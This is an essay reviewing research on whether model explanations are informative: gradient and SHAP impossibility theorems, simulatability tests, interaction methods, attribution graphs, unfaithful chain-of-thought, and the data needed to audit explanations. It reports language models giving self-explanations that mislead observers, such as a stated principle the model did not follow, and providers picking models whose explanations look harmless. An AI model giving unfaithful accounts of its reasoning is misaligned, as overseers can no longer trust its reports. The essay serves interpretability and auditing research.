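The requirement of certainty is the easiest premise to doubt. Suppose 95% of the models that a bank's training procedure could have produced stay within 0.01 of their tangent at $x_0$, for all incomes within £10,000 of the applicant's. If she uses the gradient to forecast her score at a higher income in that range, she will be right to within 0.01 in at least 95% of cases. Yet if the other 5% could be any functions in a rich class, the theorem implies that the gradient is uninformative, because the definition depends only on which functions are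 possible, not on how probable they are.

The models have to be close to their tangent at $x_0$, not just to some straight line, because even a nearly constant model can have a steep gradient at $x_0$.

Günther and colleagues left open a high-probability version of the theory, which would need a probability distribution over models. Existing work on "probabilistic explanations" addresses a different problem. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, for example, fixes the model and requires the explanation to hold for most inputs.

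The 95% figure is also an average over all the gradients the applicant might see. For example, there might be 1,000 equally likely models. The 950 well-behaved ones have gradients between −5 and 5, while 40 of the other 50 have gradients above 50. An applicant who sees a gradient of 80 can be certain that the bank's model is badly behaved around her. If she sees a gradient between −5 and 5, the chance that the model is well-behaved rises to about 99%.

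#### Average performance doesn't rescue every method

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often complete and linear attributions match the sign of the slope, on average over a very simple class of models, the functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, they found that the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of the models.

With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the slope at 1 is $2a - 1$ and the score is $0.36a - 1$. These have opposite signs for the 31% of models where $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78. Someone who ignored the score and always answered "the output falls" would also be wrong for 31% of the models.

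The stated range holds only under a further condition on the baseline, for example that it averages zero. If the baseline is the single point 0.9, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the models, because the comparison is with an input close to $x = 1$.

The failure also comes from reading only the sign of the score. Someone who knew the class and the baseline could set the score equal to $0.36a - 1$, solve for $a$, and recover the whole function. So even the average-case result depends on what the recipient knows and how she uses the score.

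#### When the recipient distrusts the provider

An applicant who distrusts the bank can't rely on the 95% figure, because it describes what training tends to produce, and the bank chooses which model to deploy. If the bank trains 100 models independently, the chance that at least one is badly behaved around $x_0$ is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, and it can deploy that one. Günther and colleagues cite research on how developers can search for models whose explanations look harmless.

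The figure can be meaningful if the provider cooperates, but someone has to establish it. If a bank trained 59 models with different random seeds and all 59 were well-behaved around $x_0$, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of models trained this way are well-behaved there. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theorems do not rule out training producing helpful structure, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to chance on the networks they trained.

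Günther and colleagues emphasise that their results also cover providers with the best intentions, and the proofs don't depend on the provider's motives. But the demand for certainty seems too strict when the provider is cooperative. A developer who has studied many models from the same training procedure can reasonably trust a gradient that is uninformative by the theorem's standard, while an applicant can't reasonably trust one from a bank with something to hide.

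### When behaviour at other inputs matters less

Most uses of explanations involve predictions about other inputs. But Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

Debugging still concerns other inputs, but the developer can run the model on them herself. Suppose one of 100 features is corrupted and each takes a minute to check. Checking them in random order takes her about 50 minutes on average. If the five features with the highest attributions include the corrupted one half the time, starting with those five reduces the average to about 28 minutes. She doesn't need a guarantee, because she checks each suggestion before acting on it.

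People may not need to learn anything about the model to make a decision about the world. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with which words LIME highlighted. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

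### Measuring how much an explanation tells

Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries and how much a person would need. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure similar quantities, but they differ in who the learner is and what the learner is learning about.

#### What the method learns

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, count the bits that LIME and KernelSHAP can extract by querying a model with some features masked. They assume that $k$ of the $d$ features matter and that every set of $k$ features is equally likely. Identifying the right set then takes

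$$\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

bits, or about 26 bits for 5 features out of 100. If each query supplies at most half a bit, no method can reliably find the set with fewer than about 50 queries, however much computation it uses. Dividing an image into more patches increases $d$ and with it the number of bits needed. Curvature in the model reduces the bits per query, because the deviations from a linear fit act as noise.

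This limit concerns how well the method can compute its own explanation, not whether the finished explanation tells the recipient anything.

Bits can also measure the finished explanation. The *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) takes the five highest-ranked words in an explanation and estimates what share of the uncertainty about a yes-or-no label they remove. If both labels are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, so highlights that leave 0.8 bits remove 20% of it.

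#### What an observer can predict

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 language models that explained their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and say why. A second language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer for a patient who differs in at most two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

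$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

An increase from 70% to 79% would score 0.3. Across 7,000 pairs of inputs, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, with raw gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so some of the information was specific to the model being explained.

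The averages include some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again. Explanations can evidently be useful on average without supporting the kind of guarantee that the theorems require.

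*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave none of five predictors an advantage. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

How well a feature attribution helps predict a model's answers depends on whether it identifies influential words or sentences. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three language models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Telling GPT-5-mini which sentence had most influenced the first answer raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while telling it the most influential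 word made almost no difference. Showing it the answering model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points.

Much of that last gain probably came from information about the passage. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other models' answers. Only the 6-point difference can be attributed to information about Llama in particular.

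*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such tests can mislead. The classifier was right on exactly half the inputs in each test set, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. Predictors given no examples or explanations matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes there without having learned anything about it. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly, with the clearest gains on texts whose emotions were hard to tell apart.

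Hiding the class names makes this shortcut harder to use but creates another. Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which class, for example that Class 0 meant "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it scored higher than every real concept-based method. They recommend including such an empty explanation in every test of this kind, so that researchers can tell when a high score is uninformative.

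#### What a decision-maker can gain

Guo and colleagues distinguish between how much an explanation could help an ideal user and how much it helps actual users. In one test, the user had to decide whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five of the classifier's most important internal features, extracted by a sparse autoencoder. Three features gave an ideal user almost all the available benefit. A language model standing in for human users gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five, so most of the useful information in the explanation went unused.

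## Whether the theorems apply to frontier networks

The strongest negative results assume that the recipient of an explanation can put no limit on the model's complexity, but she can if the model is a language model with a known architecture. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that is about 128 billion bits, so networks of this design can compute at most about $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different functions. The exponent is higher for a larger model, but the number of functions is still finite.

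As with the bank's model that fits in a one-megabyte file, an explanation that rules out a function in this class is informative under Günther and colleagues' definition if that function differs from every remaining one on inputs that occur in the data. Taken literally, the theorems about unlimited classes therefore don't cover a network whose architecture and numerical precision the recipient knows.

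The finiteness of the class is not very reassuring, because the class is so large. On any sample of up to 128 billion inputs, it could contain enough functions to produce every pattern of yes-or-no outputs, both before and after the explanation. A million prompts is far too few for an auditor to get any guarantee from finiteness alone.

Worst-case limits on smoothness are just as loose. If each of 32 layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of 10, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of $10^{32}$. A curvature bound of that size guarantees a gradient forecast to within 0.01 only up to a distance of about $10^{-17}$, which is far too small to register in 16-bit arithmetic.

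Text creates a further difficulty because two functions may differ only on inputs that correspond to no text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient explanation describes how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. But Llama's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens, so nearly all the nearby lists of numbers correspond to no token. A function could have a steep bump around $x_0$ that ends before the nearest real token, which would change the gradient without changing the output on any text.

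SHAP has a similar problem when it replaces words with a mask symbol, since real prompts hardly ever contain that symbol. Two networks that differ only on masked texts can give every user the same answers but have different SHAP scores. If the class contains enough such pairs, these explanations can be uninformative even though the class is finite.

### What the theorems require of the model

Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tabular data and leave text and language models to future research. Their proofs would need some changes for text, for example to handle embeddings and mask symbols, but the idea of altering a function where the sample has no inputs still applies.

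The theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients requires much less model complexity. A storage limit that rules out extremely narrow bumps still allows a function as simple as the three-piece Model B, which had the same score as Model A but moved in the opposite direction. Rounding could make two otherwise equal scores differ, but the user would then have to base her conclusion on the last digit.

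The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes continuous features. They say it would also work for discrete features that take more than a few values, but would need more notation. Whether text qualifies depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a language model scores job applications, and one applicant mentions that she is a nurse. If the model adds up a contribution from each word, and the baseline is a fully masked text, the attribution for "nurse" is exactly the change in the score that masking the word would cause. But it doesn't show how the score would change if she had written "doctor", because the method never runs the model on that word. A position in a text can hold any of 128,000 tokens, so the theorem's reasoning still applies when the user wants to know the effect of replacing one word with another.

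Other theorems don't require a rich class. Suzuki and Wang, whose result covers language models, consider only computable functions. The conflict between recourse and continuity arises even for $t^2$.

### How complicated trained networks are near real inputs

A model class can contain erratic functions that training never produces. To find out whether a gradient is a good guide to a particular network's behavior, researchers have to measure how the network behaves around real inputs.

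One early approach was to count the linear pieces of ReLU networks. In theory, the number can grow exponentially with depth. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and feeding its output into a copy of itself doubles the number of pieces. With 50 such layers, 100 units produce $2^{50}$ pieces, or about $10^{15}$. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their experiments suggested that the count also stays far below the theoretical maximum after training.

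Having few linear pieces suggests that a network is less complex, but it doesn't tell us much about the network's gradients. A function with a thousand linear pieces can trace a smooth curve, with each slope slightly different from the last, or a sawtooth whose slope reverses from each piece to the next. The gradient is a useful guide to the first function and a very poor guide to the second. Many language models also use smooth units instead of ReLU, so they have no linear pieces to count.

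Measuring steepness directly is difficult too. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each layer gives an upper limit that can be far too high, as in the example with 32 layers. Testing many inputs gives only a lower limit, because the steepest point may be untested. For a large network, the two limits can be many orders of magnitude apart.

#### Networks trained to be smooth

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training for smoothness. In adversarial training, they look for small changes to the training images that would fool the network, and train it to classify the changed images correctly. Günther and colleagues connect their theorem with the readable gradients of networks trained this way. Those gradients fit the theorem if adversarial training also lowers the curvature.

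A readable heat map isn't necessarily informative. A map that outlines the gazelle in a photograph looks convincing whether or not it predicts how the network's score changes when someone edits the gazelle. One cited paper attributes readable gradients to the network's robustness against changes that make an image less realistic. If so, a map may look like a gazelle mainly because the network responds little to such changes. To show that the map is informative, researchers would have to use it to predict the network's outputs on other images.

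A Lipschitz bound of 1 guarantees that a network gives nearby images similar scores, but the gradient adds nothing to that guarantee without a limit on curvature. The findings on smooth networks also come from image classification, so they don't show that large language models are similarly smooth.

#### Local forecasts inside a language model

There is some direct evidence that a language model can behave predictably around real inputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this on Pythia-410M, an open model with only 410 million parameters. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activity into features, switched off one active feature at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

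They had forecast each change beforehand from the model's behaviour at the original point. If $\Delta h$ is the change to the layer's activity, the forecast is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h^{\mathsf T} G\, \Delta h,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the probabilities are to tiny changes in each direction. Across 303 interventions, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured changes. Simply ranking the features by how active they were gave 0.896. A forecast based on the gradient also did very well at ranking the interventions by the size of their effect on a chosen objective, with a correlation of 0.987.

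The altered functions in the proofs of Günther and colleagues would fail this test, because their gradient at a point is unrelated to their outputs a short distance away. Pythia evidently doesn't behave like that in the directions tested. But a rank correlation only shows that the forecasts are in the right order, and it would be the same if every forecast were ten times too small. The interventions also changed the model's internal activity rather than its prompt, and switching off one feature may be a much smaller change than replacing a word. The result gives good reason to doubt that training produces the worst functions in the class, but it doesn't show how far a gradient can be trusted in a frontier model.

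### Explanations in terms of words

Words often affect a language model's output in combination, and a separate score for each word can't express this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", a review that becomes negative when "never" is masked.

Suppose a model's score for this sentence is 1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and 0.5 with neither. SHAP gives each word $+0.25$, which makes them look like two mildly positive words. SPEX instead describes the output with a Fourier transform:

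$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k).$$

Here $m$ records which words remain, $k$ ranges over all sets of words, $\langle m, k\rangle$ is the number of remaining words in $k$, and $F(k)$ measures how strongly the words in $k$ act together. In the example, the pair's coefficient is 0.875 and the single words' coefficients have size 0.125, so the explanation correctly shows that the pair matters most.

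A text of 1,000 words contains $2^{1000}$ possible sets of words, so nobody could calculate a coefficient for each one. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large. They choose which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique developed for sending messages over noisy channels, and decode the model's outputs to find the sets with large coefficients. They warn that the method can fail if many coefficients are large.

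They tested the explanations by using them to predict the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Task and input length | Average number of interactions found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
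| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about paragraphs, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The experiments used two small models, DistilBERT for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the questions. SHAP scored very poorly partly because the test measures how well its values predict the output on masked text, while they are designed to add up to the output on the full text.

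The explanations are very short for how much they predict. Listing 82 sets of up to five words from a 1,500-word review takes about 3,800 bits, plus a number for each set, yet the list predicts a large part of the variation over $2^{1500}$ masked texts. This is consistent with the network being simple around that review. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions in language models are close to zero.

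But the test mostly makes large changes to the text. A random mask removes about half the words, so a 1,500-word review nearly always loses between 690 and 810. An explanation could do well on these masked texts and still be wrong about the effect of changing one word. Kang and colleagues also ran a second test that started from the full text, in which each method chose a few words whose removal should change the output most. SPEX beat the single-word methods on long inputs there too. Neither test used new, realistic prompts, and for a rich class, an explanation of masked texts doesn't constrain the model's outputs on such prompts.

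One case study using SPEX shows that an explanation of this kind can still lead to a useful experiment. It used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The problem adds that pulling it might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered that one should not pull the lever in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative values to many words in the sentence about strain, even though that sentence is another reason not to pull. Rerunning the model without the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is evidence that the sentence had been lowering it.

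#### The cost of finding interactions

With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by a factor of ten. It uses the fact that when several words matter together, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. In two tasks, when one word was removed from each of the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the largest. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to imitate the model on masked texts and extracts the interactions from them. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full collection of trees. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters.

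Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their own method, ProxySHAP, can estimate and correct this difference, and it had lower error than earlier methods across 54 datasets. But the correction becomes very noisy for large groups of words. For large inputs, they recommend it only if the number of model runs is much greater than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the size of the largest group. For groups of up to three words in a 1,000-word input, that is far more than a million runs per explanation.

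Readers may also struggle with the results. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that people who marked the relevant parts of a text produced a simple list of words, and it questions whether interactions suit the way people think. Kang and colleagues concede that working through the interactions by hand can be slow.

#### Do token attributions agree with the model?

Models that process both images and text have their own attribution methods, and these vary widely in quality. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight of them on visual reasoning tasks. In one test, researchers reveal parts of the input in order of their attribution scores, and a method does well if the model's original answer quickly becomes likely again. On a set of mathematics problems, the methods scored between 0.42 and 0.75. VTRACE came first on these problems, but a simpler method that follows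 the model's attention came first on visual puzzles, so an auditor can't assume that a method that did well on one task is the best choice for another.

### Attribution graphs

Some researchers try to avoid the limits of input scores by looking inside the model. Their most ambitious explanations are attribution graphs, which trace the steps inside the network that lead from the words of a single prompt to the model's next word. A graph might show that one group of features detects the word "opposite", another detects "large", and both make "small" more likely.

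To build such a graph, researchers first replace the parts of the model that are hardest to read. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method on an 18-layer language model, replaces the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately. A second network, called a transcoder, learns to imitate the MLPs using many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later layer.

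The transcoder imitates the original imperfectly, so the researchers add an error term wherever their outputs differ. They also hold the model's attention fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The resulting model behaves exactly like the original on the chosen prompt. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to that prompt, so the match isn't guaranteed on other prompts.

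Without the error terms, the replacement model can process any prompt, but it makes many mistakes. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the original work, the largest replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the approach to an image generator and replaced all 32 of its MLPs at once. The resulting images kept the overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

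Researchers must therefore choose between a description that fits one prompt perfectly and one that covers every prompt but is often wrong. The theorems about explanation length suggest a tradeoff like this, although they don't predict the size of the error. The replacement model is also large. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers. Each feature has one list of 2,048 numbers for reading from the model and another for every layer it contributes to. That comes to about 20 billion numbers to explain a model with 1.2 billion weights, so only the graph for a single prompt is small enough to read.

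#### How much of the computation the graph captures

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features that researchers might be able to interpret. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them for simplified graphs, which group similar features. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that flows through these features. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to each step that comes from the features, with more weight given to important steps. For full graphs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95.

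The two numbers can differ because errors accumulate along a path. Error terms make the output correct without explaining it. If 95% of the influence at each step came from features and the rest from error terms, and the steps were independent, a path of four steps would avoid the error terms about 81% of the time. A completeness of 0.95 therefore makes the explanation sound more complete than it is.

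High scores don't prove that the graph shows the model's own steps. Lange and colleagues, in a 2026 post cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), argue that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits. For example, if the original model computes an intermediate result in layer 5 and uses it in layer 10, a transcoder feature in layer 5 could learn to produce the final result directly. The graph would then omit a step even though the output was correct.

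Coverage is also limited. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for making these graphs, has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used graphs to judge whether generated code was correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, though a page of text is several times that length, and kept at most 8,192 features per graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the method's public release, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps, which fairly summarizes the measurements.

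Attribution graphs only partly escape the impossibility theorems. They can distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps, a difference that the definition of Günther and colleagues does not capture. But like other local explanations, a graph is weak evidence of how the model will behave on other prompts, because it holds the attention and the error terms fixed, and both change with the prompt. If a feature in the graph appears to represent "opposite", researchers still have to check that it plays the same role on other prompts.

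### The model's written reasoning

Language models can also explain themselves in words. This is the only explanation most users see, and it is much easier to read than a graph. But as Kang and colleagues point out, the explanation is itself an output of the model and has the same limitations as its other outputs.

In a rich class of models that give an answer and a justification, for any model and any loan application, there is another model that writes exactly the same about that application but decides every other application differently. The justification is therefore uninformative on this class, as a gradient would be. But a correctly computed gradient is at least a true statement about the model at $x_0$, while a model can write "I refused the loan because of the low income" even if income played no part in the decision.

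In practice, written explanations carry some information, as Mayne and colleagues found when they used them to predict language models' answers to related questions. But 5% to 15% of those explanations misled every predictor, and a user can't tell from that rate whether the explanation in front of her is misleading.

A model's answer can depend on reasoning it writes beforehand but not on a justification it writes afterwards, so researchers can test whether the model uses its reasoning. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 408 and then answers 408, a researcher can change the number in the reasoning to 418 and let the model continue. If the answer stays at 408, the model probably didn't rely on that line. If it changes to 418, the line affected the answer, although the model may also have relied on things it didn't write down.

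*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for such omissions by comparing the written reasoning with what happens inside the model. It traces circuits for selected words of the reasoning and combines them into a graph for each sentence. A mismatch could reveal a reason missing from the written reasoning, but it can also come from an error in the graph, because the method uses a replacement model that only approximates the original.

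## How much data it takes to check explanations from outside

Most people who receive an explanation can't trace a model's internal steps, and they may have good reason to distrust the provider, who can manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless. They can still pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check whether the two agree. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that this check can take an enormous amount of data. The amount depends mainly on the share of the population each explanation covers.

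### What the auditor measures

The auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants, gets a random sample of inputs, the model's yes-or-no decision on each, and an explanation of each decision. The explanation at $x$ is a region $R_x$ containing $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model within that region. Anchors have exactly this form. For gradients and LIME, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg take the region to be a small ball and the rule to be a linear classifier.

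The local loss is the share of the region on which the rule is wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

For example, if a bank's anchor is "income above £40,000, so grant" and the model refuses 8% of the applicants who earn more than that, the local loss is 0.08. The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, such as 0.1, and counts an explanation as bad if its local loss is at least $\gamma$. The explainability loss is the share of applicants who get a bad explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss, which can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

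The locality, $\lambda$, is the share of the data distribution that the smallest region covers. If the narrowest anchor applies to 2% of applicants, $\lambda$ is 0.02. A provider can reduce every local loss to zero by shrinking each region to the explained point, but then the explanations only repeat the predictions.

The auditor's estimate of the explainability loss has two tolerances. If $\gamma = 0.1$ and both tolerances are 0.01, explanations with a local loss between 0.099 and 0.101 may or may not count toward the estimate, and the estimate may be off by a further percentage point.

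### Why small regions defeat the auditor

To measure a local loss directly, the auditor needs several sampled applicants in the same region. If each region covers one applicant in a million, nearly everyone in a sample of 10,000 will be alone in their region. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that she can't get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions.

A small example shows how. Two banks use the same anchors, all of which predict "grant", and each anchor covers the same tiny share of applicants. At each bank, the regions are split evenly between four local losses:

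| | Local losses | Share of regions with a local loss of at least 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 1%, 7%, 13%, 19% | 50% |
| Bank B | 0.51%, 10%, 10%, 19.49% | 75% |

At both banks, the model refuses a randomly chosen applicant 10% of the time. It refuses both of two random applicants from the same region 1.45% of the time, and all three of three 0.235% of the time. Each pattern of decisions among up to three applicants from one region has the same probability at both banks. Until some region contains four sampled applicants, the auditor has no evidence about which bank she is auditing, however many regions she looks at.

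Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct such pairs for any small tolerance. With both tolerances at 0.01, each set contains 24 local losses, and the two explainability losses are about 50% and 54%. The auditor learns nothing about which of these two losses is right until one region contains 24 sampled applicants.

Their theorem covers every auditor and almost any data distribution with a continuous feature. For each, some model and explanation method will make her estimate wrong at least a third of the time if the number of data points satisfies

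$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the larger tolerance. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the limit becomes proportional to $1/\lambda$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the smallest region covers one billionth of the data, about 73,000 points are still too few.

This figure is conservative, because the theorem as stated includes another factor of $1/\varepsilon$ that is missing from the line of the proof where this formula appears. Including it raises the figure to about 7.3 million. The construction requires an even larger sample, because each of its regions covers between one and four billionths of the data. Even in a sample of a billion applicants, the chance that any region contains 24 of them is below 1%.

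### When there is enough data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits her data into two batches. For each explanation in the first batch, she finds the inputs from the second batch that fall in its region. If there are enough of them, she estimates the local loss by calculating how often the explanation's rule disagrees with the model's decisions on those inputs. She reports the share of these explanations whose measured local loss is above $\gamma$. She needs only decisions for the second batch, so people who never received an explanation can contribute data.

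To get this guarantee with $\gamma = 0.1$, tolerances of 0.01 and 95% confidence, she has to check 3.3 million explanations, each against 6.4 million inputs in its region, because distinguishing a local loss of 0.099 from 0.101 takes a very precise measurement. The formula gives a total of about $1.8 \times 10^8/\lambda$ points, or $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ when $\lambda$ is one in a billion. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow at nearly the same rate as regions shrink, but their actual values are very far apart.

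Less precise audits can be practical. Measuring one local loss to within five percentage points takes at most about 400 applicants in the region. If every region covers at least 5% of applicants, a sample of about 8,000 decisions should include about that many from even the smallest region.

Locality is also a crude measure, because it depends only on the smallest region. Suppose a bank divides its applicants into 100 regions, and one region covers only one applicant in a billion. Then $\lambda$ is one in a billion, even though the auditor could ignore that region and still get almost the same result.

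Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, use a measure that avoids this problem. They count the inputs in the largest set where no input lies in another's region, which gives 100 for this bank. They study how to estimate the average decision in the region around each input, which for an anchor amounts to its precision. They prove that the amount of data needed grows at most roughly in proportion to this count, even for a rich class of models. If all the regions are tiny, the count is huge, so their result supports the earlier negative one.

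They also show that an auditor may need a lot of data even if she knows the model completely. Suppose the model grants loans to everyone who earns more than £40,000 unless they are self-employed. The anchor "earns more than £40,000" then has a precision of 0.95 if 5% of those applicants are self-employed, and 0.6 if 40% are. She can't tell which from the model's weights, so she has to find out who applies.

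### How small the regions can get

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a geometric example to show that accurate explanations may require extremely small regions. The data are split equally among three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The model outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. The spheres are very close together. At $d = 10$, if the middle sphere has radius 1, the outer radius is larger by about three millionths, and the inner radius is smaller by even less.

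The paper proves that, for any point on the outer sphere explained by a ball and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. That limit is about 1 in 20,000 at $d = 10$ and about 6 in $10^{48}$ at $d = 100$. At $d = 100$, a sample of everyone alive would almost certainly not contain another person in such a ball.

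The proof pairs each point on the middle sphere with the point directly outside it on the outer sphere. The two have different labels, so a linear rule gets both right only if its flat boundary passes between them. A large ball contains a wide, curved patch of each sphere, so a flat boundary can pass between only a small share of the pairs. The rule gets at least one point wrong in at least two thirds of the pairs, so it is wrong on at least a third of the two patches. Those patches make up at least half of the data in the ball, so the rule is wrong on at least one sixth of that data. If the ball reaches mainly the inner and middle spheres, the same argument applies to them.

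One step of the published proof relies on the false claim that a patch extending 60 degrees from its centre covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of a sphere. At $d = 10$ that limit is about 1 in 20,000, but the patch covers almost 6%. A patch that covers 1 in 20,000 extends only about 25 degrees, but it is still far too curved for a flat boundary to separate spheres this close together, so the theorem holds.

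The example depends on the form of the explanation. The rule "The distance from the centre is almost exactly 1, so no" is perfectly accurate and covers a third of the data. The difficulty comes from using flat shapes to describe a round one, as when decision trees approximate a circle. The spheres also get closer together as $d$ grows, which real data need not do.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg infer the locality of real explanations from how the methods work, without measuring it. A SmoothGrad map highlights the pixels of one photograph, so they think the linear rule it implies is unlikely to classify other photographs correctly. Anchors for images cover pictures that combine part of the original with other images, and such pictures hardly ever occur naturally. They think anchors for tabular data with few features can be audited, because the method looks for rules that cover as many people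 as possible. This seems plausible, but someone would have to measure $\lambda$ for methods in use to know how often an audit is hopeless.

### How far the negative result reaches

The lower bound describes a worst case, in which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose the model and the explanation method to defeat the auditor and cluster the local losses around her threshold. She can answer some easier questions with much less data. Suppose every region covers one billionth of the data. A sample of a million applicants then contains about 1,000 cases in which one applicant falls in another's region. Checking the rule against the decision in each case gives the average local loss to within about three percentage points. But Banks A and B have the same average, so this estimate wouldn't help her tell them apart.

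The explanations in the proof are also odd because they predict "grant" even for applicants the model refuses, whereas a real anchor always matches the decision it explains. Requiring a match wouldn't help the auditor, though, because she already knows the decision and so knows what a matching rule would predict. With matching rules, Banks A and B would have explainability losses of 52% and 75%, and the data still wouldn't distinguish the two banks.

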